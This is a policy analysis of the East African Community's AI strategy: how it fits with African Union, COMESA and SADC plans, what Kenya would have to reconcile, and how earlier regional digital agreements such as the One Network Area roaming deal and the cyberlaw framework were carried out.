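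To make the mark work, the Alliance would need to write test questions, keep some of them secret so that developers couldn't train a model on the answers, and set a passing score. It would have to repeat the tests whenever a company released a new version of its model. It would also have to choose which varieties of Kiswahili to test. People in the eastern Congo speak it quite differently from people in Zanzibar, so a model that does well on standard Kiswahili could still confuse a Congolese farmer.

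Developers also need a reason to apply, which ministries could give them by buying only certified systems.

Kiswahili is a reasonable place to begin because it has about 250 million speakers, according to Channel Africa. Panellists in Kigali favoured combining it with support for local languages, which will take much more work. South Sudan's information minister, Ateny Wek Ateny, told the conference that his country alone has more than 60 communities and many languages. Most of these languages would need a recording project before any certificate could be offered.

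## How does the strategy fit with other African AI plans?

The African Union, the Smart Africa alliance, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) and the Southern African Development Community (SADC) also have AI plans, or are writing them, that cover some or all of the Partner States. Their principles are similar, so a government can support all of them without much difficulty. Problems would start if the organisations issued different rules on data or AI suppliers, because seven of the eight Partner States also belong to COMESA, SADC or both.

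### The African Union's continental strategy

All eight Partner States belong to the 55-member African Union. The Union's Executive Council, which normally consists of the members' foreign ministers, adopted a continental AI strategy in Accra in July 2024.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers 15 areas, including regulation, skills, datasets and investment. The first two years are for groundwork, such as national strategies, training and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The EAC's strategy covers 2026–2031, so it begins shortly before the review, which would be a good time to ask for changes.

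National governments have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the continental strategy into their own plans. Regional blocs have a supporting role. The African Union wants them to help governments find gaps in their laws, encourage public and private investment, and help prepare common African positions for global negotiations. It also wants national and regional councils to oversee AI rules.

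The African Union calls for a "regional instrument" on sharing data and moving it across borders for AI. "Regional" could mean the whole continent or a single bloc, so it is unclear whether Africa would have one agreement or the EAC, COMESA and SADC would each have their own.

The regional blocs at least started from the same text, the continental strategy. Daniel Murenzi of the EAC contributed to it, as did staff from COMESA and SADC.

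#### How much has the African Union carried out?

The groundwork phase is due to end in December 2026, and the results so far are mixed. In 2024 the African Union counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies, and Rwanda was the only EAC member among them. Kenya has since adopted one, and Uganda and Tanzania are drafting theirs. All three were already working on AI policy in 2024, so it is hard to say how much credit the African Union deserves.

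Progress is easier to see in peace and security. The African Union has set up an advisory group on AI in this field, which will serve for four years and must report every six months, according to *AU Advisory Group on AI*. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 and discussed a common African position on AI. A month earlier, a workshop in Kigali adopted a plan for the African Union and the regional blocs to use AI in early warning of conflicts, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*.

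The African Union also planned an index of AI readiness, a public dashboard showing progress, an annual conference on AI safety, and an ethics board to review proposals for large new AI systems, but it is unconfirmed whether any of these exists. In April 2026 the African Union's Peace and Security Council was still calling for AI rules suited to African conditions, according to Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism*.

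Slow delivery is a problem beyond AI. The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 183* counts 39 decisions, 18 declarations and two resolutions from the African Union's February 2026 summit, and points to "persistent implementation gaps".

#### Data rules

The African Union's Data Policy Framework, published in July 2022, is non-binding guidance that encourages governments to make their data rules compatible so that data can cross borders safely.

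A separate treaty, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, has been in force since June 2023, but only for countries that ratify it. Rwanda was among the first 15 to do so, but Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda were not.

Kenya's data regulations accept ratification as one of the safeguards, so a company in Nairobi can rely on Rwanda's ratification when it sends ordinary customer records to Kigali. To send them to Kampala, it would need another legal basis unless Uganda has since ratified.

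### Two AI declarations from Kigali

The Africa Declaration on AI and the EAC's Kigali Declaration are easy to confuse because both come from meetings in Kigali in early April, a year apart. The African Union, Smart Africa and national governments endorsed the Africa Declaration of 4 April 2025, which is continental. The Kigali Declaration of 1 April 2026 concerns only the EAC.

According to CIPIT, the Africa Declaration's supporters meant it to fit with the continental strategy and the Data Policy Framework. They also backed an Africa AI Council to coordinate the work. The council comes under Smart Africa, an alliance of governments, companies and international organisations that promotes digital development.

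Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, which includes 42 heads of state, according to allAfrica's press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). These leaders give the council political weight, but it is not an organ of the African Union and cannot make rules for the EAC.

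Participants in the EAC's Digital Leaders Forum referred to the African Union's AI council, but they may well have meant Smart Africa's, since the African Union's own advisory group deals mainly with peace and security.

### COMESA's AI framework

COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 countries, is preparing a regional AI strategy, an action plan, and model policies and regulatory frameworks. In *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*, Whitehead (2026) reported in July that consultations would cover all members, starting with Kenya and Zambia.

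The Kenyan consultation opened in Nairobi on 29 June and was due to last four days. The first two days were for AI, including Kenya's readiness, gaps in its rules and what it could contribute to a common framework, according to COMESA's *Kenya Hosts Stakeholder Consultative Engagement on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other two days were for digital inclusion, meaning access for groups such as rural communities, refugees and disabled people.

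The Star's *COMESA seeks harmonised AI policies to drive inclusive digital transformation* (2026) reported that Timothy Were, a Kenyan official, cited Kenya's national AI strategy and asked for harmonised regional policies. The Star says Were works in the State Department for Trade, while COMESA says he works in the ICT ministry. If The Star is right, different parts of the Kenyan government may be handling the COMESA and EAC plans.

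COMESA has held a similar consultation in Kigali with Rwanda's ICT ministry, according to ITWeb's *COMESA maps regional AI strategy*, and it opened another in Malawi in August. COMESA does not appear to have adopted any of the planned texts.

COMESA is consulting people in each country before it settles its strategy, while the EAC already had a draft when officials from the Partner States discussed it in Kigali. The African Union wants governments to base their national AI strategies on open public consultation. COMESA's method is closer to that, although its workshops seem to be for selected groups rather than the general public.

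COMESA can afford this because the World Bank supports the work through a digital programme for eastern and southern Africa. The Star reports about $10 million in support, while COMESA's *News & articles* page puts the programme at $2.5 billion. The smaller figure is probably COMESA's own share. It is nearly four times EASTECO's proposed annual budget, though COMESA may spread it over several years.

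### What is the Southern African Development Community doing?

SADC has 16 members, including Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has been moving slowly towards common AI rules for several years. A regional forum in Namibia adopted the Windhoek Statement on AI in 2022, and SADC's ministers approved a broader digital strategy in 2023.

In June 2025, SADC (2025) told the region's parliamentary forum that it was planning a model AI policy and regulatory framework. A year later, DailyNews' *Sadc develops regional AI strategy* (2026) reported that the work had begun. ICT and transport ministers met in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, on 26 June 2026 and discussed the responsible use of AI in infrastructure and public services, but SADC's official account (2026) does not mention them adopting an AI strategy.

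The SADC Parliamentary Forum, which brings together national parliaments, is working separately on a model law on AI. ZBC News' *SADC PF Symposium urges region to embrace AI with responsible regulation* reports that delegates at one of the Forum's meetings encouraged it to finish the draft. Southern Africa could therefore have separate AI texts from its ministers and its parliamentarians.

### Which Partner States belong to more than one bloc?

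| Partner State | COMESA member? | SADC member? | Regional AI plans, including the EAC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Yes | No | 2 |
| DR Congo | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Kenya | Yes | No | 2 |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | 2 |
| Somalia | Yes | No | 2 |
| South Sudan | No | No | 1 |
| Tanzania | No | Yes | 2 |
| Uganda | Yes | No | 2 |

The African Union's strategy also covers all eight Partner States. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the most plans to follow. Tanzania is the only Partner State in SADC but not COMESA, so its AI rules could diverge from those of Kenya and Uganda even if all three governments followed their regional commitments.

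### What would Kenya have to reconcile?

Kenya would have to fit its national AI strategy, draft policy and data-protection law with at least six regional or continental texts.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Legal effect on Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| African Union continental strategy | Adopted July 2024 | Guides national plans |
| African Union Data Policy Framework | Published July 2022 | Guidance only |
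| Africa Declaration on AI | Endorsed April 2025 | Political promise at most |
| Kigali Declaration | Endorsed April 2026 | Political promise |
| EAC strategy | Probably adopted October 2026 | Depends on the wording of the ministers' decision |
| COMESA AI strategy and model policies | In preparation | Model policies would be optional; the rest is unclear |

The plans agree on most general principles. The African Union and the EAC's ministers both favour risk-based regulation, transparency, more local datasets and AI that works in African languages. Kenya could sometimes satisfy several organisations with one measure. For example, the African Union recommends a public register of AI systems that lists who may be affected and how to complain. If Kenya created one, it would also be acting on the Kigali Declaration's promise of transparency.

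The plans duplicate one another mainly in the new bodies and funds they propose. Kenya's draft policy includes a national AI council, the EAC has its Digital Leaders Forum, and Smart Africa has its own council. The EAC's ministers want a regional AI fund, the African Union has proposed a fund for responsible AI, and organisers of the 2025 summit in Kigali have proposed a third. The *AI Roadmap for Africa*, from the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, also covers the same years as the Union's continental strategy.

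The EAC's strategy **could conflict with Kenya's plans** over data. Kenya plans local hosting, while the EAC aims to move data between its members. The continental strategy does not settle this tension, because it supports both national control of data and "regulated data flows".

AI suppliers could run into a similar problem. Suppose a Kenyan company sells a credit-scoring tool to lenders in Uganda, Tanzania and Zambia. Kenya shares membership of both the EAC and COMESA with Uganda, but only the EAC with Tanzania and only COMESA with Zambia.

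Suppose the EAC classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires an independent test, while COMESA's model policy calls only for a self-assessment. The company would need the test for Tanzania and the self-assessment for Zambia. Uganda would have to choose between the two or write a rule that satisfied both. SADC could add a third rule, which would apply in Tanzania and Zambia but not in Kenya or Uganda. The extra paperwork might cost a small company more than it could earn in the smaller markets.

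Binding rules would make this worse, because Kenya would have obligations under two treaties and the EAC could not excuse it from those to COMESA. As with national laws, definitions would be easier to agree on before COMESA and SADC finish their texts.

Kenya's data-protection office has drafted guidance on AI that cites only national laws. CIPESA, which works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, warned that this could make Kenya's rules inconsistent with the African Union's.

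### Could the blocs rely on voluntary guidance?

In February 2024, the digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which is voluntary for companies and governments. It has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and includes a risk assessment template and examples of how organisations have applied the advice. ASEAN added a guide on generative AI in 2025.

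Voluntary guidance has advantages for the EAC. It needs no ratification, and officials can update it when the technology changes. A country with no AI regulator can still give the template to a hospital. Two overlapping blocs can publish slightly different guides without putting anyone in breach of the law.

But a guide cannot make a Kenyan regulator accept a test done in Uganda, or allow patient records to cross a border. National rules can also still diverge. Vietnam, an ASEAN member, passed its own AI law in December 2025.

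In 2023, ASEAN began to supplement its guidance by negotiating a binding agreement on the digital economy, which is meant to cover matters such as cross-border data. A similar division would suit the EAC, with voluntary guidance on the general principles of responsible AI and binding agreements on the few things that have to work the same way in several countries.

### Do several frameworks waste scarce staff?

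The plans probably compete for officials' time at the moment, because each needs meetings, comments and reports, often from the same small group of people. The EAC held its workshop in Kampala in spring 2026. SADC's officials and ministers met from 22 to 26 June, and COMESA opened its workshop in Nairobi three days later. Large ministries can send different people to each event. In a small ministry, the same person may have to attend all three discussions of AI principles, which takes time from work such as testing a hospital's AI system.

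The main argument for regional blocs is that the African Union is too large to do everything itself. Its members range from countries with working AI institutes to ones where many people lack electricity. A smaller bloc can deal with a particular border, language or market. The EAC can also bind its members, which a continental strategy cannot.

Some problems need regional cooperation. Arnold (2026), in *Advancing Regional Regulatory Sandbox Cooperation for Data-Driven Growth in SADC*, found that southern Africa's regulatory sandboxes mostly focused on finance, had little involvement from data-protection authorities and rarely coordinated across borders. A start-up that passes a trial in one country may have to begin again in the next. Neighbouring regulators are better placed to fix that than African Union officials.

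So far, however, the three blocs have mostly responded to continental policy by writing further policy. The EAC's university network is a partial exception, because it assigns work to particular institutions. The argument for regional blocs will be stronger once one of them has an agreement that lets hospitals share data or companies sell AI systems across borders.

The EAC, COMESA and SADC already have a joint forum, the Tripartite, which produced a free-trade agreement. They could use it to agree on a single definition of high-risk AI and one annual progress report that each government could send to all its blocs. But the Tripartite has its own delays. A Zambian minister has urged COMESA's members to speed up work on measures adopted by COMESA ministers, according to Lusaka Times' *COMESA member states urged to accelerate ratification and digital integration*.

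The EAC could take a quicker step by publishing its strategy. COMESA and SADC could then copy its definitions where they suit their members, and people at COMESA's consultations could point out conflicts before drafting ends. Officials can share the text privately, but that would not help a company in Nairobi or Lusaka that has to work under the resulting rules.

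## Have earlier regional digital agreements been carried out?

Partner States have carried out earlier regional digital agreements only in part. The EAC's most successful digital agreement, the One Network Area, made mobile calls between Partner States far cheaper, but two have not joined and two others apply it incompletely. Ministers approved recommendations on data protection in 2010, but no Partner State passed a data-protection law until 2019. The 2024 regional science conference produced 30 resolutions, but nobody has published how many of them governments have carried out.

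### The One Network Area

When someone uses a phone abroad, the foreign network charges the person's home network a wholesale price, and the home network charges the customer a higher retail price. In the EAC, these roaming prices once had little to do with costs. *East Africa One Network Area roaming initiative* (Horvitz and Forge, 2016), a case study for the UN's telecommunications agency, found that the highest price in Tanzania for calling another EAC country was about 60 times the lowest. Some governments also put surcharges on incoming international calls, and in one case the surcharge made up 86 per cent of the wholesale price.

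No government could fix this alone, because Kenya's regulator can control what Kenyan companies charge visitors from Rwanda, but not what Rwandan companies charge visiting Kenyans.

In May 2014, members of the Northern Corridor, a group that included Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, agreed at a summit to create a One Network Area by 31 December. Receiving a call while roaming would be free, and governments would drop their surcharges on calls within the area. Phone companies could charge each other no more than 7 US cents a minute, and their customers no more than 10 cents.

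Each group had a clear job. National regulators collected price data from the companies and proposed the caps, ministers approved them, and the companies renegotiated their contracts with one another. The EAC's Council of Ministers adopted the framework in November 2014 and the heads of state endorsed it in February 2015, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). Kenya and Uganda used their existing communications laws and published the new rules in their official gazettes.

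| Partner State | When it started | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | October 2014 | Taking part |
| Rwanda | October 2014 | Taking part |
| Uganda | January 2015 | Taking part |
| South Sudan | January 2015, before it joined the EAC | Taking part |
| Tanzania | Later; date unconfirmed | Not fully implemented |
| Burundi | August 2024 | Not fully implemented |
| DR Congo | – | Not joined |
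| Somalia | – | Not joined |

#### What happened to prices and traffic?

Jimmy Mwesigye of Airtel Rwanda told a meeting in November 2026 that the retail price had dropped from $3 to 10 cents, and that the wholesale price of a call home had dropped from as much as 50 cents to 4 cents.

About a year after the start, cross-border voice traffic had also tripled in Kenya and Uganda, risen nearly fivefold in Rwanda and grown thirtyfold in South Sudan, according to Horvitz and Forge. Some of that growth was probably fraud. Criminals use equipment called SIM boxes to send calls from outside the region through local SIM cards, so that the calls look regional and qualify for the low price.

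Tanzania's prices came down much later. Its regulator reported that the average price of a call to another EAC country fell by 61 per cent between March and June 2025, to about 248 Tanzanian shillings a minute. International calls reached 156 million minutes in three months, up from 9 million four years earlier (The Citizen's *Cheaper roaming across East Africa could unlock new opportunities for SMEs* (2025)). The price cut came only at the end of those four years, so it cannot explain all of the increase.

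The companies seem to have lost little. Only one gave Horvitz and Forge its revenue figures. Roaming provided 1.34 per cent of that company's revenue in 2014 and 1.10 per cent in 2015. Many companies supported the plan from the start, possibly because they wanted to end the surcharges.

#### Where did it fall short?

Burundi started carrying out the framework almost ten years after the Council adopted it, even though Council decisions bind every Partner State. Some countries were delayed partly because the surcharges were in finance laws, which parliaments had to amend first.

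A country can join the agreement without all of its companies taking part. Andrew Changa of the East African Communications Organisation said that some governments report having implemented the agreement when only about four of their six or seven companies are taking part.

Some companies that do take part charge too much, though it is unclear how many. Zawya reported in 2026 that the EAC Secretariat had found companies defying the caps, and gave three examples:

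- Yas, in Tanzania: up to 29 cents a minute
- Vodacom, in Tanzania: 9.6 cents
- MTN, in Rwanda: 8.2 cents

Zawya compared these prices with a cap of 7 cents, which was originally the wholesale cap. The original retail cap was 10 cents. Vodacom and MTN were both below that, and only Yas clearly exceeded both caps.

Fixed caps can also become unrealistic. When South Sudan's currency fell from about 3 to 19 pounds per US dollar, the local price of a regional call no longer covered the 4 cents a minute that companies paid to connect it.

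The biggest weakness is that nobody monitors the whole system. In 2014, communications ministers recommended that regulators meet every three months to review progress. Consultations with the companies had also shown the need for a long-term legal framework. In November 2026, Francine Rutazana, a member of the regional parliament, said there was still no regional framework for checking compliance.

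The EAC has drafted a replacement framework that would cover all eight countries, add text messages and data, and strengthen enforcement. Governments had planned to add texts, data and mobile money by 2016. Experts validated the new framework in May 2026. In July, the ministers responsible for communications endorsed it and sent it to the full Council. It is unconfirmed whether the Council approved it in November.

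### The cyberlaw framework

In 2006, the Council of Ministers asked for a common framework for laws on online trade and government services. A task force of officials and business representatives wrote it with funding from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. According to *Regional Case Study* (Achieng, 2015), the task force drafted the first part in 2007 and 2008, and ministers approved it in 2010 and the second part in 2013. The first part covers electronic transactions, cybercrime, data protection and consumer protection, and the second covers subjects including intellectual property and online taxation.

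The framework consists of recommendations to governments, some of them very weakly worded. In the EAC's text, for example, the task force recommends only that governments "give consideration to" protecting internet companies from liability for what their users post. Each country had to write and pass its own laws, and the EAC Secretariat was responsible for monitoring them. Achieng, who worked at the Secretariat, does not mention a deadline.

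The table covers the five countries that belonged to the EAC at the time.

| Partner State | Electronic transactions, March 2015 | Data protection, March 2015 | Data-protection law passed | Years after the 2010 approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Law | Bill | 2019 | 9 |
| Uganda | Law | Bill | 2019 | 9 |
| Rwanda | Law | Bill | 2021 | 11 |
| Tanzania | Bill | Bill | 2022 | 12 |
| Burundi | Draft Bill | Bill | Unconfirmed | – |

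It is hard to say how much the framework influenced the later laws. The African Union adopted a data-protection convention in 2014, and the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Both gave African governments other models and reasons to act.

Achieng argues that the framework trained officials, built agreement and gave legal support to mobile money. The first two claims are plausible, since the task force took an intensive course before drafting. The third is weaker, because Kenya's M-Pesa service launched in 2007, three years before ministers approved any part of the framework. Achieng also acknowledges that online trade in the region did not match the presence of cyberlaws.

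The framework did not make the laws compatible either. Kenya and Uganda, for example, still set different conditions for sending health records abroad. Kampala Post's *EAC Advances Cross-Border Data Governance with New Regional Framework* (2024) reported that the EAC was still working on common data rules in December 2024. In the Kigali Declaration, ministers again promised to harmonise data governance, 16 years after approving the first part of the framework.

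### The 30 resolutions of 2024

The third regional science conference ended in Nairobi in March 2024. Its resolutions covered everything from genetically modified crops to digital finance. EAC's *Establish regional genetic store to preserve genetic materials for future generations* (2024), the official press release, describes many of them, including calls to:

- create a regional store of genetic material;
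- suspend taxes on new digital businesses for a fixed period;
- fund science and technology PhDs for graduates under 30;
- use AI more for analysing data and predicting when machines need maintenance;
- consider a "Decade of Diaspora Return" to attract experts living abroad.

Most were requests to governments, universities or "stakeholders" in general. The press release gives no budgets or completion dates.

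Most of the progress that Sibomana and colleagues list, such as training and scholarships, is work that EASTECO, IUCEA and universities could do themselves. The list does not include the tax break or the genetic store, which would have needed governments to change a law or agree to spend money.

Even the apparent successes are hard to check. The conference asked for PhD scholarships for people under 30, because most doctoral students in the region were in their 40s and 50s. Sibomana and colleagues report that scholarships for students have begun, but not how many there are, whether they are for PhDs, or whether they go to young graduates. The organisers promised to share more details later.

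### What made the difference?

| | One Network Area | Cyberlaw framework | 2024 resolutions | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Council decision and national rules | Recommendations | Political promises | Depends on the ministers' decision |
| Named responsibility | Regulators, ministers and phone companies | Governments, with the Secretariat monitoring | Mostly general groups | Not public |
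| Deadline | 31 December 2014 | None known | None known | Runs to 2031; no other dates public |
| Funding | Companies bore most of the cost | UNCTAD paid for drafting | None specified | €5 million for the EAC AI Alliance; nothing announced for the AI fund |
| Commercial incentive | Strong: lower surcharges and more calls | Mixed | Mostly weak | Varies by project |
| Result by 2026 | Much lower prices; six countries in, two of them partly | At least four of the five original countries have data-protection laws | Some programmes; total unknown | Too early to tell |

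The One Network Area had almost every advantage, so the table cannot show which one mattered most. Comparing countries and subjects within the same agreement is more useful.

The Council's roaming decision applied to both Kenya and Burundi, but Kenya started immediately and Burundi took almost a decade, so legal force was not enough to ensure prompt action. It helped that the willing countries did not wait for the others. Kenya and Rwanda began in October 2014, before the Council had adopted the framework.

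Incentives seem to have affected which of the cyberlaw framework's recommendations countries carried out. By 2015, three of the five countries had laws on electronic transactions, but none had one on data protection, although the same set of recommendations covered both. Companies and ministries gain directly when electronic contracts are valid, whereas data protection mostly gives them new duties. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the transaction laws may be older than the framework.

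Clear targets do not guarantee progress either. The EAC's industrialisation strategy for 2012–2032 sets a target of raising manufactured goods to 60 per cent of merchandise exports. Andrew Mold of the UN Economic Commission for Africa said in February 2026 that manufacturing had recently been stagnating or shrinking as a share of the region's economy (ECA's *East African community dialogue calls for stronger regional action to boost industrialisation* (2026)).

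These three cases cannot reliably show how likely the AI strategy is to succeed. They are not a random sample of EAC agreements, and no one can know what would have happened without the agreements. Internet calling apps, for example, might have pushed roaming prices down anyway. AI is also harder to regulate than phone calls. Anyone can compare a price with a cap of 10 cents, but checking whether a lending system treats applicants fairly takes expertise and access to data.

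The record is still a reasonable guide to which parts of the strategy to try first. The most promising are probably those that save companies money and that a few willing governments can start. If Kenya and Rwanda accepted each other's tests of medical AI, for instance, a supplier would pay for one test instead of two. A shared data centre would be much harder, because governments would first have to find the money and agree on a site. In either case, the EAC should decide at the start who will check compliance. It has still not settled this for roaming after 12 years.

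### Do political disputes stop the work?

The most serious dispute is between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In January 2025, the armed group M23 captured Goma, a large city in eastern Congo. UN experts have reported that Rwanda supports M23, which Rwanda denies. The two governments signed a peace agreement in Washington that June, but fighting continued.

The conflict has damaged the EAC's political and security work. The bloc sent a regional force to eastern Congo in 2022, and the force left in December 2023 after the Congolese government declined to extend its mandate. In January 2025, Congolese President Félix Tshisekedi did not attend the EAC's emergency summit on the fighting.

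The effect on AI work is less clear. No Congolese or Burundian minister was among the listed speakers when ministers endorsed the Kigali Declaration, and both countries are in dispute with Rwanda, which hosted the meeting. But Somalia had no listed speaker either, and it has no comparable dispute with Rwanda. The Congo also owes more to the EAC budget than any other member, though it is unclear whether the reasons are political or financial.

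Trade disputes are more routine but affect businesses directly. In July 2025, Tanzania banned foreigners from several kinds of small business, including mobile-money transfers, and Kenya objected. An AI company planning to sell across the region might reasonably wonder whether its industry could face a similar ban. Akankwatsa reported that the Bill the Council approved in November 2026 is meant to reduce discriminatory taxes, road-user charges and administrative restrictions.

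Internet shutdowns could undermine computing shared between member countries. Tanzania cut off internet access during its October 2025 election, and Uganda did so around its January 2026 election. If a hospital in Kigali relied on an AI system running in Kampala, a Ugandan shutdown might cut the hospital off from it, depending on which connections the government blocked. No shutdown is known to have stopped a joint EAC project, but few EAC services yet depend on servers in another member country.

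#### Has technical cooperation continued?

Burundi's entry into the One Network Area is good evidence that earlier regional digital agreements have been carried out. Burundi joined in August 2024, although Rwanda was already a member and Burundi had closed their shared border that January. Joining is stronger evidence than attending a meeting, because it required Burundi to change its phone tariffs.

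Congolese and Rwandan officials supported a stronger roaming agreement in consultations in August 2025, according to the EAC (2025). The consultations took place country by country, so the two sides may not have met. But officials from all eight Partner States attended a trade meeting in Kigali in February 2026, and all eight sent delegates to the AI conference the following month, also in Kigali. Two Congolese businesses won recognition at the conference in a competition for young people and women.

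Regulators then met in Dar es Salaam in May to work on the roaming rules, according to the Burundi Times article *Could East Africa finally end expensive roaming?*

Technical work can therefore continue despite serious political disputes, at least when it requires little trust, but sharing sensitive data requires much more. For example, a Congolese ministry might send an official to a workshop in Kigali and still refuse to store patient records on a server there.
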